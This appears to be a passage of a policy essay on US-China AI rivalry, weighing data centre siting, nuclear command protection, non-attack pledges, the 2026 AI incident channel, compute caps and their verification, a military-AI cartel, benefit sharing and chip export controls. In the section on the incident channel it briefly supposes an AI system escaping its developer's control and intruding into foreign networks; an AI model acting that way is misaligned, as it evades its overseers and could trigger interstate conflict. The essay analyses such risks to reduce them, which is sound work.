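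Mueller's and Delaney's arguments support opposite choices about where to build data centres. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should put them in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to escalate. Mueller notes that a state can make its threats more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, because an attacker would then expect a harsher response.

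Remote siting makes a strike easier to order but less dangerous if it happens. Suppose a strike on a remote site has a 5 percent chance of leading to a wider war, and one that kills many people in a city has a 20 percent chance. Building near the city then lowers the risk of war only if it makes a strike less than a quarter as likely. That is a lot to expect, especially since building near a city does nothing to prevent covert sabotage, the most likely kind of attack. Building there also uses residents as a shield. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined and the United States has not, states are to avoid placing military objectives near densely populated areas where feasible. Remote siting is therefore the better choice at any takeoff speed, and it has little effect on the arms race.

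### Nuclear forces and promises not to attack

Protecting nuclear forces lowers *V* for a worried state and raises *C* for anyone thinking of attacking its data centres. The side effects depend on the method. Backup communications, better authentication of orders and control systems with no outside connections threaten nobody. More warheads and launchers would also make retaliation more certain, but the rival would probably respond with more weapons or sensors of its own. The worst way to protect missiles is to plan to launch them on warning of an attack, before they can be destroyed, because this leaves leaders only minutes to detect a false alarm.

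These protections take years to install, so they help in a fast takeoff only if governments start beforehand. Fearon recommends investing in redundant communications and secure control systems even with current technology.

A promise not to attack AI projects is quicker to make. Mazarr makes such promises the first step of his strategy of resilience. India and Pakistan set a precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites the agreement covers every January since 1992, even after fighting a war in 1999. Each country learns from the lists where the other's installations are, but this matters less for large sites that satellites can already see.

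An AI version of the pledge would have to specify whether breaking into a company's network to copy a model counts as an attack. It would also be incompatible with MAIM, whose supporters want the threat of attack to stay believable. In a slow takeoff, the pledge could make sabotage less acceptable, and a breach could give governments an early sign of bad faith. In a fast takeoff, a government that expected ruin would probably ignore the pledge.

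A country could also promise not to misuse an advantage. Delaney considers rules that would forbid American AI systems from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a system without that ban. This would bind future leaders more tightly than a speech. He doubts that Washington would restrict itself that much, and China would need some way to confirm that the models followed the rules.

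### Warnings, red lines and the talks of 2026

On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to the White House, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the White House called the subject "SI", for super intelligence, and China's State Council called it AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

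The channel helps crisis stability. If an AI system escapes its developer's control and breaks into foreign networks, the intrusion could look like a state attack, and a prompt warning might stop the victim from retaliating. Suppose a government thinks an intrusion is as likely to be deliberate as accidental. If its rival would report 60 percent of accidents in time and falsely report 5 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents, a warning lowers the estimated chance of a deliberate attack from 50 to 8 percent.

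By the same calculation, the channel makes an unreported accident look more like an attack. If no warning comes, the estimated probability of an attack rises from 50 to 70 percent, because a government with a working channel would probably have used it to warn of an accident. The government may have sent no warning because the company kept the accident quiet.

The two governments therefore need to agree on what each must report, and they had not publicly done so by the autumn. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The channel was still in development in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about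 its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Talks also depend on who attends. The United States sent technical experts to a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

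The dialogue goes beyond the purpose of the channel, as the governments plan to use it to exchange good practice in testing advanced models. This could bring their views of the danger closer together, which would also help arms race stability, because one government that doubts the danger is enough to start a race. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what either country may build.

Trump and Xi reached an understanding on the use of AI in war when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent described it in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would leave a drone free to choose its own targets in a small clash. *Trump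 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

The understanding would not slow the build-up, but if both armed forces followed it, it would help crisis stability by making a "flash war" between automated systems less likely. This would be true at any takeoff speed, though commanders would find the understanding harder to honour as AI systems got faster.

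The understanding is also a kind of red line, on one use of AI. Agreed red lines on AI development are harder to set, for the reasons critics gave about MAIM. Mueller adds that a precise line makes a threat more believable but lets a rival safely go right up to it. Leaders also dislike fixed commitments, and he notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to act on theirs in the past decade. So a clear line can make the timing of an attack more predictable while the race continues below it. A country may cross the line in small steps during a slow takeoff, or before anybody can respond during a fast one.

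### Limits on computing power and how to check them

A limit on computing power would cap the number of advanced chips a country could use to train AI, or the size of a single training run. It is the most direct way to slow the build-up, because each government would know that its rival could not get far ahead by buying more chips.

The effect of a limit on computing power in a crisis resembles Schelling's missile arithmetic. If each country has 1,000 units of computing power, a secret stock of 100 gives a cheat 10 percent more than its rival. If a treaty cuts both to 100, the same secret stock doubles the cheat's computing power. Deep cuts therefore need much stricter verification than a generous cap does. A limit is also more useful before a fast takeoff than during one. Better algorithms can get more out of the chips a country already has, but developers need computing power for the experiments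 that produce those algorithms, so an early cap might allow more time for diplomacy.

Governments could check such a limit in several ways, none of which the United States and China have yet used in an agreement with each other.

Chip tracking starts with a register of each chip's serial number and owner. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip registered in Singapore but located in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Chip tracking is the method closest to ready. In late 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said it had built optional software that could report where its chips were. But tracking does not show what a chip is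 computing, and American software cannot track chips that China designs and makes itself.

Inspectors could count the chips, read the electricity meters and examine the cables between machines. They would not have to check every chip. If 1 percent of the chips in a data centre are missing or in forbidden use, a random check of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Inspectors have decades of experience with nuclear sites, but the two countries have no agreed procedure for AI data centres, and sampling cannot detect a site that a government has not declared.

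In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key installed by its manufacturer to sign a report on the software it is running, and an inspector can check the signature remotely. If the approved software kept a tally of computation, the reports could show that no training run had passed the limit. Cloud companies already use attestation to assure customers that their data is safe, but under a treaty it would have to withstand tampering by a government with physical access to the chips. In 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors using equipment worth less than $1,000. China would also have to trust keys that an American company had created. Proving which training run a chip performed is harder, and the methods for doing so are still at the research stage.

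Tracking and inspections could therefore support a rough cap on declared data centres fairly soon, but a tight limit on particular training runs would have to wait. Delaney considers verification research worth supporting whatever one thinks of MAIM, because it gives governments the option of a deal later. The political prospects for a deal are poor for now. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a disagreement over whether to have global rules at all.

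### The dead zone and the cartel

Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the same collection as Mueller, think that better verification technology will not make traditional arms control work for AI. They compared the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions and how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and armed forces. States agree most easily on limits when the two versions look different or when the technology is confined to a few uses. Nuclear technology is confined in this way, so an inspector at a power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

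AI does badly on both features, which puts it in the "dead zone" discussed under visibility, where any inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating would also expose secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They expect AI to put other weapons in the dead zone too. For example, a self-steering cargo ship could carry missiles, and a crewless warship would lack the living quarters that once gave warships away.

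Policy can sometimes reverse this. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles launched from similar sites. The armed forces then moved their missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. As a result, outsiders could tell the two apart, though nobody had made these choices for that purpose.

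Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading countries and companies deliberately do the same for AI by forming a cartel. Members would put digital marks in military AI systems, run them on distinct chips and separate networks, and make the systems' decisions easier for people to audit. Regular audits would check compliance, and countries outside the cartel would have to accept the rules to buy advanced military AI. They base the proposal on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and kept sensitive technology from India until they granted it an exemption in 2008.

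Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells for more, and governments are large enough customers to create a similar premium for AI that follows the rules.

The cartel would help arms race stability, because rivals that can recognise each other's military AI do not need to arm against every delivery drone. It would do much less to prevent a strike on an AI project, because the model a rival fears may be running in a commercial laboratory, unconnected to any weapon, and marking a missile's software gives the rival no information about that model.

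The proposal also assumes a fairly slow and even contest. In a note, Vaynman and Volpe say cooperation could fail if a country could keep a large advantage secret for long, or if the first to reach AGI could use it to eliminate its rivals. They expected breakthroughs to be fairly public, but the American government knew about the 2026 cryptography findings well before other countries.

Vaynman and Volpe's diagnosis is more convincing for the uses of AI than for its production. Inspectors can count the advanced chips in a data centre, but they have to read a trading algorithm's code to learn whether it could guide a missile. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that chips are a useful choke point, citing DeepSeek's success despite export controls. That success shows that limiting chips only imperfectly limits capability, which is a reason to set the limit with a margin for error.

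### Sharing the gains and withholding the chips

Sharing the benefits of AI makes losing the race less bad. In the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues' model, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 20. A country that accelerates alone gains a quarter of the difference, or 20, which is more than a shared cost of 10. If each country could count on the winner handing over 25, the prizes would be 75 and 45. Accelerating alone would then gain only 7.5, so neither country would do it against a restrained rival. The loser would also have less reason to attack.

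Both effects depend on countries believing that the winner will share the benefits. Mueller advises making benefits continuous and conditional on good behaviour, so that each side always has something to lose. He adds that a multinational AI project might reassure Beijing even if it excluded China, provided that America's allies seemed likely to restrain it. Countries could start by sharing medicine or safety research, which would do little to help a rival attack. A slow takeoff would give them time to build a record of such exchanges, but in a fast one a country would be relying on the promise of a rival that may soon have no need to keep it.

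American policy on chips works in the opposite direction. AsiaOne reported that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. Chinese companies could also rent computing power in data centres abroad. On 16 November, days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department took steps to restrict their access to advanced chips in those data centres. Bessent said afterwards that the administration had curtailed remote access.

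Supporters expect the controls to give the United States a large enough lead to proceed cautiously. The controls have the most effect in a fast takeoff, because China cannot build a chip industry in a few months, but they are also most provocative then. In the earlier example, the laggard was tempted to strike when the lead was nine months but not when it was three. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race might feel as Japan's leaders did in 1941, when desperation led them into a disastrous war. An American oil embargo had contributed to that desperation.

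In a slow takeoff, chip export controls may speed up the arms race they are meant to help the United States win. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind. Restricting remote access also makes foreign computing harder to monitor. American suppliers can see some of what their customers abroad are doing, but they can't see computing that moves to Chinese chips in China or track it with their software.

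The controls also affect diplomacy. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. The Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted in Asia Times in July that the United States would not compromise on access to technology or export controls, which he said were the issues China cared about most. China's interest in these issues makes chips one of the few things Washington could offer in exchange for verified limits. The controls could give China a reason to accept inspectors, but only if Washington would lift them on known conditions.

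### Which measures are worth taking

The table gives the likely effect of each measure. Supporters of MAIM would dispute the entries on hardening and on pledges.

| Measure | Crisis stability | Arms race stability | What takeoff speed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying models, keeping spare capacity | Helps | Little effect | Quick enough for either |
| Burying and dispersing data centres | Helps once finished, harms before | Mixed | Dangerous to start during a fast takeoff |
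| Concealing whole sites | Mixed | Harms | Worse in a fast takeoff |
| Building away from cities | Probably helps by limiting escalation | Little effect | Little |
| Protecting nuclear command | Helps | Little effect | Must come before a fast takeoff |
| Adding nuclear weapons | Mixed | Harms | Too slow for a fast takeoff |
| Pledges not to attack | Helps a little | Helps a little | Weak in a fast takeoff |
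| Incident channel | Helps if both use it | Little effect | Most valuable in a fast takeoff |
| Red lines on AI development | Helps if visible | Little effect below the line | Hard to apply at either extreme |
| Limits on computing power | Mixed | Helps | Best agreed before a fast takeoff |
| Sharing benefits | Helps if believed | Helps if believed | Harder to believe in a fast takeoff |
| Chip export controls | Harms if the lead becomes threatening | Mixed | Strongest and most provocative in a fast takeoff |

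A government that does not know how fast AI will improve should begin with the measures that help whether progress is fast or slow. It can keep backup copies of models and spare capacity, protect nuclear command systems, keep people in charge of weapons, and get better at tracing attacks. It can also agree with its rival on what the incident channel is for, then rehearse using it. Research on verification is another such measure because it keeps a later agreement possible. None of these measures requires much trust in a rival, and the government can start the unilateral ones at once.

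Heavy hardening is worth starting early, with an explanation, but starting it during a crisis is a bad idea. Export controls are a bet that superintelligent AI will arrive soon, and they would be safer with published terms for lifting them.

Nearly all the measures that suit every takeoff profile improve crisis stability. Measures that would slow the build-up need either verification that is only partly ready or promises that a winner could break. A government that adopted every measure that suits all profiles would therefore be less likely to enter a war over AI by accident, but it would still be in an arms race. A generous cap on computing power at declared sites is the most promising way to slow the race, because counting chips is easier than inspecting code and a small amount of cheating would matter less.
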